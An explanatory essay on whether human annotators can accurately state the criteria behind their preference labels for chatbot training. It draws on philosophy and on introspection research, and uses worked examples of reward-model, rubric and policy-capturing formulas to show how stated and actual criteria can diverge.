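# Whether Human Annotators Can Articulate the Criteria Behind Their Labels

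## The difference between recognising a category and stating its basis

Data annotation means labelling items so that a machine-learning system can learn from them. An annotator, or rater, is a person who does this work for a company or research group, for example by sorting photographs, marking comments as abusive or choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Annotators often label items well without being able to state the criteria they used. Many projects nevertheless collect a reason with each label, called a rationale, which may be free text, highlighted words or ratings of separate attributes. How far a project can rely on rationales depends on how well people can state the basis of their judgements, a question that philosophers and psychologists studied long before chatbots existed.

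Much of the data that shapes chatbots consists of preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of these pairs released by the chip maker NVIDIA and reprints some of the worked examples from the annotators' guidelines. In one example, the prompt asks for an account of photosynthesis and of how plants cope with changing light. Response 1 runs to about 250 words, with two numbered stages and a bulleted contrast between low and high light. Response 2 covers much of the same material in about 120 words of plain paragraphs. The guidelines label Response 1 slightly better, on the grounds that both answers are correct but Response 1 has better style and formatting and gives additional facts.

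That reason is partly about the two responses, and anyone can check that Response 1 does have more formatting and more facts. But it is also about the rater, and that part is true only if the decision depended on formatting and facts. If it did, removing the numbering and bullets from Response 1 without changing the words should weaken or flip the preference at least some of the time, and padding Response 2 to 250 words without adding a fact should not make the rater favour it more. If padding alone changes the rater's choice, the reason was accurate about the responses but wrong about the rater. The pair, the label and the reason together are not enough to tell whether the reason was right about the rater.

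### Three things called "the criterion"

People who run annotation projects use the word "criterion" for the rule in the instructions, for whatever determines the labels, and for the reason an annotator gives. These are already hard to match to one another in the photosynthesis example.

Under the guidelines, annotators rank responses on instruction following first, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. Needless length counts against a response, and when two responses tie on everything else, the annotator should pick the shorter. "Slightly better" is only for pairs with no difference in instruction following or correctness, so formatting is a valid reason for that label. "Additional facts" is harder to classify. If the facts make the answer more complete, they belong under correctness, and "slightly better" is the wrong label. If they are irrelevant, they count against Response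 1. They might just qualify as helpful explanation, which belongs under clarity. So even an example justification, written to show annotators how to apply the rules, includes a reason that the rules do not clearly contain.

Cues are measurable features of an item, such as its length, that may influence its label. A researcher can find out which cues drive the labels without asking the annotator, either by fitting a statistical model to many labels or by editing the items and checking whether the labels change. The reason an annotator gives, by contrast, is their own account of why they chose the label.

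Wittgenstein (1953) drew nearly the same distinction in *Philosophical Investigations* when he asked what we mean by the rule a person proceeds by. It might be the hypothesis that best fits how we see him use his words, the rule he looks up, or the rule he gives us when we ask. Wittgenstein then asked what "his rule" could refer to if observation shows no clear rule and the person offers a definition but is ready to withdraw it.

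Raters can apply a different criterion from the one their instructions were meant to convey, even when every rater is consistent and candid. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Each could apply their own reading consistently and explain it honestly, so asking them to label the same items again would not reveal the problem.

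The reasons annotators give for a label may differ from the criteria that influenced it. Wang and colleagues had a language model classify about 6,600 of their annotators' justifications by what each one discussed. Helpfulness came up in 77.5% of them, correctness in 61.4% and verbosity in 23.6%. Stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness came up in only 5.9%, and sycophantic ones, such as agreeing with the user, in 1.4%. The team took these low figures as a sign that its guidance to focus on substance had worked, but noted earlier research in which the same factors substantially influenced human judgements. The figures count only what annotators wrote. Annotators given such guidance know which reasons to write down, so a friendly tone may have continued to influence their labels without being mentioned, and the justifications alone are not enough to establish whether it did.

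### Four ways a stated reason can fail

Suppose the annotator is sincere and the reason still does not account for the label. There are four quite different situations this could be.

An annotator may have no access to the basis of their judgement. *Tacit Knowing* (1962), by the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi, observes that a cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still cycle perfectly well. It also cites an experiment in which two psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. People came to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but when questioned they picked out the wrong ones. An annotator in that position will still fill in a box marked "reason". Experiments on introspection can test how often people are in that position.

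An annotator may also have access to the basis of a label but lack the words for it. Wittgenstein's example is knowing how a clarinet sounds. Polanyi's is a witness who has seen a face but can only give a description that would fit millions of people. The British police of the time therefore used a file of 550 slides of features such as eyes, lips and chins, from which the witness chose the nearest match. To the extent that the file works, it does so because a witness can recognise a feature he could not have described. Similarly, an annotator who only lacks the words should often be able to accept or reject a description that somebody else supplies, whereas one with no access has little to check it against.

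A third annotator names only part of the basis. Wittgenstein says that if asked what he means by a person's name, he would list some of the things he believes about that person, and different ones on different occasions. Annotation forms also make reasons selective. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a later NVIDIA dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators for a justification of 10 to 50 words, which leaves room for a couple of considerations but hardly any for how the annotator weighed them against each other. Such a reason may be entirely true, but a reader would be wrong to take it for the whole basis of the label.

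Finally, an annotator's label may have no stable basis to name. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research by Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave seemingly random answers when asked the same political question again months later. He called such answers non-attitudes. Other people form a preference on the spot from whatever considerations are salient, and would have formed a different one if the wording or order had been different. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons rest on stable preferences, especially when there is a clear gap in quality, but they worry about value-laden questions such as harm or political neutrality. When they dropped the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Task design can add to the problem. HelpSteer2 annotators could declare both responses invalid but could not declare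 a tie, a rule Wang and colleagues chose to discourage noncommittal answers. The rule probably worked, but it also required annotators with no preference to produce and justify one.

These situations look the same in a written explanation but need different remedies. A better vocabulary helps annotators who lack the words, and a longer form helps those who left things out. Neither helps annotators who cannot access the basis for their label or never had one.

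### Why a category can be usable without being definable

Polanyi and Wittgenstein both hold, for different reasons, that an annotator who cannot state a criterion may still have one.

"There are things that we know but cannot tell," Polanyi writes, and he explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. When we recognise a face, we attend to the face (focal awareness) and rely on its features without attending to them (subsidiary awareness). We know the features only through what they contribute to the whole. This changes when we attend to the parts themselves, as when we repeat "table" twenty times while listening closely to the sound and the word loses its meaning. An annotator who is asked for reasons has to make this kind of switch. Polanyi thought it could still be useful, because motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and taking a whole apart can deepen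 our understanding if we put it back together afterwards. But he warned that a clue looks different once we isolate it and stops working as a clue.

In Polanyi's account, there are still definite particulars to be found. Wittgenstein questioned whether there need be any such complete set, using games as his example. Board games share features with card games, but some of those features are missing from ball games. Not all games involve winning and losing, as patience and a child throwing a ball at a wall show. Games are connected by a network of overlapping similarities, like the build, features and eye colour that recur among members of a family, and he called this family resemblance. The concept also has no boundary that we have failed to notice. We can draw one for a special purpose, but we could already use the word without it.

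If Polanyi is right about a given category, patient study of the cues might eventually reveal the annotators' criterion. But if Wittgenstein is right, a sharp definition would be a new, related concept, and the annotators could not acknowledge it as what they had meant all along. Examples would then be a proper way to explain the category, not a temporary substitute for a definition. Wittgenstein thought the search for definitions was most hopeless in aesthetics and ethics, which are close to what raters judge when they pick the better story or the less harmful reply.

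*Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) tested the idea of family resemblance, which had until then been a philosopher's suggestion. The study used six everyday categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing), each with 20 members ranging from obvious ones like chair to doubtful ones like telephone. Four hundred students had a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. In four of the categories exactly one attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two none did. Even the shared attributes were mostly useless as definitions. For example, "you eat it" is true of all fruit but also of many other things.

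Rosch and Mervis then gave each item $i$ a family resemblance score,

$$F(i) = \sum_{a \in A_i} n_a,$$

where $A_i$ is the set of attributes credited to the item and $n_a$ is the number of the category's 20 members that have attribute $a$. An item scores high when it has many attributes that are widespread in the category. The ranking by this score matched people's ratings of how typical each item was very closely, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. So people's sense of a category had a structure, and a measurable one, without any defining feature.

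Both the students and later audiences still insisted that all members of a category must share many features, even when they could not name one that survived counterexamples. Rosch and Mervis plausibly suggested that people think of good examples when they hear a category's name, find that these have plenty in common, and assume the same is true of the rest. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common and the five least typical had 2; for fruit, the figures were 16 and 0. If annotators also generalise from typical examples, the criteria they state will fit the easy items but fail on the borderline ones, where a project most needs them.

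The evidence is limited to attributes that students could write down quickly, and the two psychologists conceded that an ingenious philosopher can always invent a defining feature. Narrower categories such as chair and car also had many more attributes common to all their members. "The better response" is a comparison rather than a kind of object, so applying the result to preference labels is an argument by analogy. Still, I see no reason to expect "better" to be easier to define than "furniture".

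### What reward models and rubrics require

None of this stops a machine from learning the category. A reward model is a model trained on human labels to score responses; developers then use its scores to train another model, the chatbot itself, in a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual recipe, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, starts from a language model and adds a final layer that turns its internal representation of a response into a single number. The link between these numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. If the responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ is

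$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, a two-point lead about 88%, and a three-point lead about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities.

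Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' labels as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when it scores below it. If an untrained model scores the longer photosynthesis answer, which the annotator chose, one point below the shorter one, it gives the label a probability of only 27%. The training step then adjusts the network so that the gap narrows or reverses. Over thousands of pairs, the model learns to give higher scores to responses with whatever features distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones.

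A reward model is trained on annotators' labels without their reasons, so it can learn a basis that nobody has stated. It can learn a weakness for long answers as easily as a fine sense of prose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the method's simplifying assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single score for each answer determines them, only the difference in scores matters, and it makes no difference which annotator gave the label. Real raters often violate these assumptions, but none of them requires raters to be able to explain their labels.

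Rubrics are another matter. A rubric is a list of written criteria, often weighted, against which a person or a model grades a response. In the form given by *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y),$$

where $c_k$ is a criterion, $s$ is the score on that criterion and $w_k$ is its weight. Somebody has to write down every $c_k$ and, in the simplest version, decide every $w_k$ in advance. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that quite different patterns of success can then earn the same total. With three points for correctness, two for formatting and one for clarity, a correct but ugly answer ties with a wrong one that is handsome and clear. A rater would not hesitate between them, but the rater's sense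 of how the criteria interact is missing from the sum.

Developers have good reason to accept these drawbacks, because they can inspect and revise a rubric in ways they can't with a reward model's score. *Focal Reward* (2026) describes rubric-based AI judges as common in current training, in place of "holistic or opaque preference signals". Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, call constitutions (written statements of principle), rubrics and automatic checkers the main way to improve today's models. They also report an articulability gap, a part of people's shared preferences that a model can learn from labels but that no written criteria found so far capture.

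Human oversight of these systems thus increasingly depends on what people can put into words, and projects now collect written reasons in bulk. HelpSteer3-Preference covers more than 40,000 samples, each with justifications from three to five people, and used over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. A project can use such reasons to audit labels by checking that annotators decided on permitted grounds, but the audit will pass a label that was based on length if the annotator sincerely wrote "more informative". A project can also train a reward model on the reasons, but the model may learn to give explanations that people find natural, whether or not they match the choices. Finally, a project can distil the reasons into a rubric. Omissions do the most lasting damage here, because a consideration that no annotator mentioned gets no weight in the reward, however much it influenced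 the labels.

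## What people can report about their own judgements

Annotators can describe the basis of a label accurately only if they know what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people know far less about this than they suppose. In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality and then explained their choice. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect when the interviewer asked.

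Nisbett and Wilson came across this effect by accident, after a failed attempt to vary the smell of the garments. In other experiments, they found people making the opposite mistake of crediting something that had made no difference. In one, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read it without a passage about the baby's filthy crib. Cutting the passage had no detectable effect on how moving readers found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact.

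In a third experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and who behaved either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent as irritating, although these were essentially the same in both versions. Their dislike of him had lowered these ratings, but they said that these qualities had made them like him less. On an annotation form that asks for a rating of each attribute, an annotator who prefers one response overall could likewise rate it higher for clarity and then sincerely cite clarity as the reason for preferring it.

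### Reasons drawn from shared theories

Nisbett and Wilson thought people made these mistakes because they explain a judgement by asking what would plausibly cause it, rather than by remembering how they made it. In their view, people take the answer from theories they share with everyone around them, and by those theories knit and sheerness are more plausible reasons for liking stockings than a place on a table. The result is often a confabulation, a sincere explanation that does not describe what produced the choice. In choice blindness experiments, where researchers secretly swap the chosen option for the rejected one, people confabulate even about choices they never made.

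If this account is right, an outsider who knows the same theories should be able to guess what people will say. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor in a crisis centre. They varied five details: whether the file described her as attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or said she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers judged the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each judgement. Observers who never saw the file estimated how such details would affect such judgements. The correlations below run from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

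| Judgement | Readers' reports and the actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers accurately reported what influenced their judgements of intelligence, for which the relevant criteria are common knowledge, but were very inaccurate about their other judgements. In both cases, their reports closely matched the guesses of observers who had not made the judgements themselves. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter standard for awareness, under which a report must be more accurate than an observer's guess. The experiment is less decisive than its correlations suggest, because each correlation covers only five details and uses group averages, which could hide individuals who knew what had influenced them.

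The stricter standard matters for annotators because they work from guidelines. Nisbett and Wilson noticed that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could describe how they weighed evidence with at least some accuracy. They attributed this to training, since these professionals had learned formal rules and could probably have recited them before seeing any cases. Similarly, an annotator whose guidelines put correctness first can write "more correct" and usually be right. Such explanations are useful to a project, but they are inaccurate when the annotator has departed from the guidelines without noticing.

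Nisbett and Wilson also listed influences they expected people to be especially likely to miss, including the order and position of items, contrast with what came just before, the surrounding context, and the absence of something. Each has a counterpart when an annotator compares two chatbot answers, such as which answer came first, how bad the previous pair was, or a warning that one answer left out.

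### Categories that resist description

Research on category learning suggests that people may master a category without being able to put its definition into words. Arthur Reber, who coined the term "implicit learning" in 1967, studied this with artificial grammars, sets of rules for stringing letters together. In a toy grammar, every string might start with T, continue with any number of S's and end in XV, so that TSSXV is grammatical and TXSV is not. Reber's grammars were more complex. People first memorised grammatical strings without knowing that the strings followed rules. Reber then told them that there were rules and asked them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. They did this well above chance but could say little about the rules. Reber concluded that they had absorbed abstract rules unconsciously, much as children acquire the grammar of their first language.

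F. Gregory Ashby, W. Todd Maddox and colleagues later asked which categories people can describe. Their learners typically sort striped discs that vary in stripe width and tilt, and find out after each answer whether it was right. Some categories are rule-based, for example "wide stripes belong to A". A rule that covers both dimensions, such as "wide and steep", can still be easy to state because the learner can judge width and tilt separately and then combine the two judgements.

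Other categories require what these researchers call information integration. If $x$ is the width of the stripes and $y$ their steepness, a disc might belong to category A when

$$a x + b y > c,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fixed numbers. Now a disc with narrower stripes can still belong to A if the stripes are steep enough. The learner has to combine the two dimensions before deciding anything, and ordinary language has no good way to say how, since width and tilt share no unit. Learners can become good at both kinds of category. Those who have learned a rule-based one can usually state the rule, while those who have learned an information-integration one usually cannot describe what they are doing.

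Ashby and Maddox attribute the difference to two learning systems, one that consciously tests rules and one that gradually links stimuli to responses through prompt feedback. In a study covered by PsyPost's *Strongest evidence yet of two distinct human cognitive systems*, J. David Smith and colleagues tried to separate these systems by withholding feedback until the end of a block of trials. People still learned the rule-based category, but they failed to learn the information-integration one and resorted to simple rules that suited it poorly.

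Comparing two answers often involves this kind of trade, as when a large gain in accuracy makes up for some loss of clarity. The tasks differ in that accuracy and clarity have names and annotators can discuss them, whereas few people have ever had to express stripe width in units of tilt. Still, the similarity suggests that annotators may find it easier to list the qualities they considered than to say how much of one they would give up for another.

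### Fair tests of awareness

A learner who cannot state a rule has unconscious knowledge of it only if they were using that rule. Shanks and St. John (1994) made this objection to the grammar experiments in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*. Someone who has memorised strings that begin with TS can accept a new string because it also begins with TS. That person cannot state the rules of the grammar because they learned only fragments of strings. Shanks and St. John reviewed several kinds of experiment and concluded that none had satisfactorily established unconscious learning. They accepted a distinction between learning rules and memorising instances, but both could be conscious.

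They proposed two conditions for a fair test of awareness, an information criterion and a sensitivity criterion. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, expanded these to four:

- Relevance (the earlier information criterion): the question must concern the information that actually drove the behaviour.
- Sensitivity: people must have good conditions for retrieving what they know, such as seeing the same cues again.
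- Immediacy: the question must come during the judgement or as soon as possible afterwards, provided that asking does not alter the judgement.
- Reliability: factors that have no bearing on the judgement, such as a wish to look sensible, must not affect the answer.

Many annotation forms would fail this test. A questionnaire at the end of a shift is not immediate, and a blank box shown after the two responses are no longer on screen is not sensitive. An annotator's stated reason may also be unreliable if they know a reviewer will read it.

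Newell and Shanks also used these criteria to reinterpret the stocking study. Suppose shoppers examine the pairs from left to right and switch to each new pair unless it seems worse than the one before. With four identical pairs, they will end up with the one on the right. Position then matters only because it sets the order of comparison, and a shopper who says "quality" is correctly reporting what they compared. Newell and Shanks liken this to a flat-hunter who views one flat a day and picks Thursday's, without the day of the week being an unconscious reason for the choice. To show an unconscious influence, Nisbett and Wilson would have had to ask about the sequential comparison, and they did not. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related philosophical argument that sceptics about introspection have tested whether people know the causes of their decision process, when they should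 have tested whether people know the process itself.

This is a good defence of the shoppers, but it is little help to a project that relies on written reasons, because position still affected which stockings people chose and their explanations did not reveal it. To remove such an effect from its labels, a project has to vary the order of the responses and compare the results, however honest and self-aware its annotators are.

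Psychologists disagree about how far the criticism goes. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that weak measures of awareness limit the evidence for unconscious influences, but thought that Newell and Shanks had understated that evidence. They also argued that people probably make some judgements they cannot report on, because of how the mind is organised. In their reply, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell rejected the starting assumption that all decision making is unconscious.

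### What memory makes available

Critics of Nisbett and Wilson had so far shown that some tests were unfair. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, offered a theory of which reports to trust. On their account, people can report what they paid attention to if it is still in short-term memory or they can retrieve it from long-term memory. People cannot report what they never attended to, such as the features by which they recognise a face. When asked for information that is not in memory, they infer an answer.

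Ericsson and Simon argued that many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's review practically required an inference. In one experiment, people received electric shocks and then had to explain why they had tolerated more than average. They could not have remembered the answer, because it depended on a comparison with people in another group. Other questions were about how people would have reacted under different conditions, came too late, or asked for a general account of many trials.

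The two sides also interpret a classic experiment differently. In 1931 Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Most then soon thought of tying a weight to a cord and using it as a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did report the hint. Those who didn't report it had experienced the solution as a single step, which would leave little in memory to report. Nisbett and Wilson relied on another of Maier's findings. He had first shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped. Both points can be true, because some people may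 have remembered the hint while others had nothing to remember and chose the cause that seemed more likely.

The rules people state can match what they then do almost perfectly. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people said which rule they were following before placing each card, and the placement matched what they had said on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another, people gave a reason for each placement, and the reason fitted on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. These were simple tasks, and in the first the stated rule may well have guided the choice. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people's accounts of their judgements are generally guesswork.

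### Accurate reports about everyday choices

The best recent evidence for introspection concerns choices closer to an annotator's. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked people to make 100 choices between two options, each with nine attributes. In two studies the options were homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third they were real films, and participants then had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. After making their choices, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

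To check these ratings, the team fitted statistical models to each person's choices. In the standard model, the value of an option is a weighted sum of its attributes, as in a rubric, with the weights estimated from the person's choices. Other models represented shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute, weighting all relevant attributes equally, or noting only which option is better on each attribute. Earlier researchers studying this kind of choice had assumed that everyone used the full weighted sum. Only about 40% of these participants did, so that assumption had probably led the earlier researchers to misjudge many people's self-knowledge and the discrepancies between their stated and captured weights.

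The average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two home studies and 0.57 for films. Around half the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, so they could score perfectly just by naming it. When participants who used only one attribute were excluded, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. People were worse at saying which shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% described their method entirely correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

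Morris and colleagues then applied Nisbett and Wilson's standard. They showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer according to how accurately they worked out that person's weights and method. The observers' average correlations were 0.17 lower than the participants' for homes and 0.25 lower for films, or roughly 0.63 and 0.32. The participants did better even though they were not paid for accuracy. They may have drawn on private knowledge, such as an old dislike of small kitchens, instead of observing their own decisions. The team thought this was unlikely to be the whole explanation, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but could not rule it out.

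These results surprised decision scientists, 147 of whom had predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the home studies. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

This evidence contradicts the claim that people have no access to the basis of their judgements, at least for choices of this kind. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments did not establish that claim either. The two researchers conceded that their studies could not show that people are never accurate, only that any access people have is not enough for accurate answers to questions asked seconds or minutes later. That narrower claim is still plausible for cues that people do not think of as reasons. Morris and colleagues put all nine attributes in a table on the screen and named them again in the questions. They did not test whether people could report the effect of something outside the table, and suggested studying subtle visual cues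 in future experiments.

Annotators have no such table, so they have to judge how correct and how clear each response is before they can weigh correctness against clarity. The experiment with the cold teacher shows how an overall impression can distort such judgements. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of attributes presented less explicitly. Their participants also had to wait seven seconds before each choice and were told to notice how they were choosing, whereas annotators often work quickly and focus on the responses. A project should therefore expect its annotators' self-reports to be less accurate than 0.80, though the study gives no way to estimate how much less.

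Annotators are also likely to differ in how accurately they can explain their labels. Individual accuracy in the three studies ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and Morris and colleagues could not explain why. Reasoning ability, attention and answers to questionnaires about self-insight did not predict it. Asking applicants whether they are introspective is therefore unlikely to identify those who will give accurate reasons.

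### Conditions that favour an accurate report

Reports tend to be more accurate when a judgement depends on a few cues that people can consider separately. An annotator who rejects an answer because it gives a false date has one conspicuous cue and a plausible reason, so Nisbett and Wilson would expect the report to be accurate. More complex reasons are harder to write down. Ericsson and Simon describe a study in which people wrote down the rule they were using as they learned a concept, and sorted a set of test items. A week later, they sorted the items again using their own descriptions, and strangers sorted them using the same descriptions. The learners' new sorting matched the strangers' more closely than it matched their own original sorting, so their descriptions had left out something they knew at the time. This loss was small overall and largest midway through learning, when people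 held complicated hypotheses and wrote longer descriptions of them.

It also helps to ask people about a judgement immediately, because even a few seconds of other work can erase what is in short-term memory. Newell and Shanks cite an experiment in which David Lagnado and colleagues had people learn to predict an outcome from several cues and rate, on every trial, how much they had relied on each one. The ratings closely matched the weights that a statistical model recovered from their predictions. In a further experiment, having to give ratings did not change how accurately people predicted, although asking for reasons affects judgement in some other tasks. In an earlier study of a similar task, by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants seemed to know much less about the cues. But they gave their ratings only after 40 test trials and did several tasks with the same cue labels in one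 session, so they may have forgotten or confused the cues.

Asking people for their reasons promptly does not help if they never noticed what their judgement was based on. Ericsson and Simon discuss people who solved a long series of anagrams scrambled in the same way. The solvers began to use the pattern without reporting that they had noticed it. With practice, a judgement that once took several conscious steps can become automatic and leave only its result in memory. An annotator may therefore give a less informative reason for the thousandth label than for the tenth, even if the thousandth label is better.

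Finally, the question has to be about the cues the person actually used. Newell and Shanks warn that people may hear "How important is this cue?" as a question about the task in general. An annotator asked how important correctness is can truthfully say "very", even if both responses were correct and the annotator chose based on tone. Someone who chose by comparing a response with remembered examples may have no weights to report, and could answer better if asked which examples came to mind.

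People also need the option of saying that they do not know. Ericsson and Simon recount an experiment in which boys and girls played a wheel of fortune while pictures signalled whether they would win or lose. One boy had learned to predict the result correctly, but when the experimenters asked how the winning and losing pictures differed, he said he did not know. They pressed him, and he gave a description that contradicted the actual signals. A form that requires a reason for every label puts annotators under the same pressure.

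## Measuring the gap between stated and actual criteria

A project has to measure both an annotator's stated criteria and their labels to find out how closely the two match. The usual method is policy capturing, in which a researcher treats a person's way of judging as a formula, or policy, and estimates it from their judgements. Psychologists have used it to study auditors, loan officers, graduate admissions committees and the roll-call votes of US senators.

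The researcher first chooses the cues. *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making* describes the classic design, in which people judge a series of invented scenarios that differ in the level of each cue. With chatbot answers, it is often easier to measure the cues in existing pairs, for example by counting words and having fact-checkers score accuracy. Each annotator then labels many pairs, because the aim is to estimate each person's weights, not the group's average.

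For preference pairs, the formula can have the same form as a very simple reward model. If $d_k$ is the difference between the two responses on cue $k$, the probability that the annotator picks the first response is

$$P(\text{first}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k d_k\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model and $w_k$ is the captured weight of the cue. The researcher fits the weights to the annotator's labels, as in training a reward model. Word counts and accuracy scores have different units, so the researcher first divides each difference by its standard deviation, which is roughly the typical size of that difference across the pairs. If length then has three times the weight of accuracy, a typical difference in length affects the annotator's choice three times as much as a typical difference in accuracy.

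The annotator also has to state some weights. *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights* (John and Edwards, 1978) compared several ways of asking for them. The simplest is to have people rank the attributes. In the ratio method, the least important attribute gets 10 points and the others get points in proportion. In the trade-off method, people say how large a change in the most important attribute would make up for a standard change in each of the others. The trade-off question is the hardest to answer, but its answer is closest in meaning to a captured weight. A captured weight also depends on the items. If nearly every response in a batch is correct, typical differences in accuracy will be tiny and accuracy will get a low weight, even from an annotator who would never accept a wrong answer. The question about stated weights should therefore refer to the pairs the annotator has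 just seen.

The researcher can now compare the two sets of weights directly, and can also compare how well they predict the annotator's labels. To compare predictions, the researcher sets aside some of the annotator's labelled pairs before fitting the weights, then counts how many of those labels each set predicts correctly. If the captured weights predict 80% and the stated weights 66%, the 14-point difference is one measure of the self-report gap, the part of the annotator's labelling that their stated criteria do not account for. The benchmark is 80% rather than 100% because no formula can predict labels that the annotator would change on another day.

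### The lens model

Policy capturing grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* applies the model to nurses, who cannot observe a patient's risk directly and have to infer it from cues in the clinical information. One side of the model consists of the correlations between each cue and the patient's actual risk, and the other of the correlations between each cue and the nurse's judgements. The correlation between the judgements and the actual risk is called achievement.

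Preference labels usually have no equivalent of the patient's actual risk, so researchers can study only the annotator's side of the lens. That side has an extra step, in which annotators turn cues into perceived qualities before they reach a verdict. They can see directly that an answer has four paragraphs, but they have to infer how informative it is from the length, the numbers, the headings and perhaps the confident tone. Each of these cues may affect several perceived qualities.

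Suppose an annotator prefers a long answer because its length makes it seem thorough. The annotator could correctly explain the choice by citing either thoroughness (the quality they perceived) or length (the cue that led them to perceive it). If a researcher asks about thoroughness but measures only length, the annotator's report will not match the captured weights, even though it accurately describes their experience.

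### How correlated cues hide the gap

Even when a researcher has measured the right cues, the size of the gap depends on which pairs the annotator labels. Suppose an annotator states weights of 0.6 for accuracy, 0.3 for clarity and 0.1 for length, but their captured weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. In one pair, the first response is one standard deviation more accurate than the second, one standard deviation shorter, and equally clear. The difference in score between the first and second responses is $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$ under the stated weights and $0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4$ under the captured weights, so the stated weights favor the first response and the captured weights favor the second.

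The two sets of weights have a correlation of −0.80, which makes the annotator's account look almost the reverse of the truth. The predictions are much closer. If the cues are uncorrelated, the correlation between the two policies' scores is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2 \, \sum_k b_k^2}} = \frac{0.24}{\sqrt{0.46 \times 0.44}} \approx 0.53,$$

where $a_k$ are the stated weights and $b_k$ the captured ones. If the differences also follow a normal distribution, the two policies pick the same response with probability

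$$1 - \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi} \approx 68\%.$$

Two unrelated policies would agree on 50% of pairs, so 68% is a modest result but not a disastrous one.

Now suppose that accurate answers tend to be long, with a correlation of 0.6 between the two differences. The numerator increases by $0.6 \times (0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2) = 0.228$, because the stated policy's weight on accuracy now often favours the same response as the captured policy's weight on length. The two sums in the denominator rise to 0.532 and 0.584. The correlation between the policies becomes 0.84, and they agree on 82% of pairs. If accurate answers tend to be short instead, agreement falls almost to chance.

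| Correlation between accuracy and length | Correlation between the two policies | Pairs on which they agree | Pairs in which the more accurate response is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.04 | 51% | 70% |
| 0 | 0.53 | 68% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 82% | 30% |

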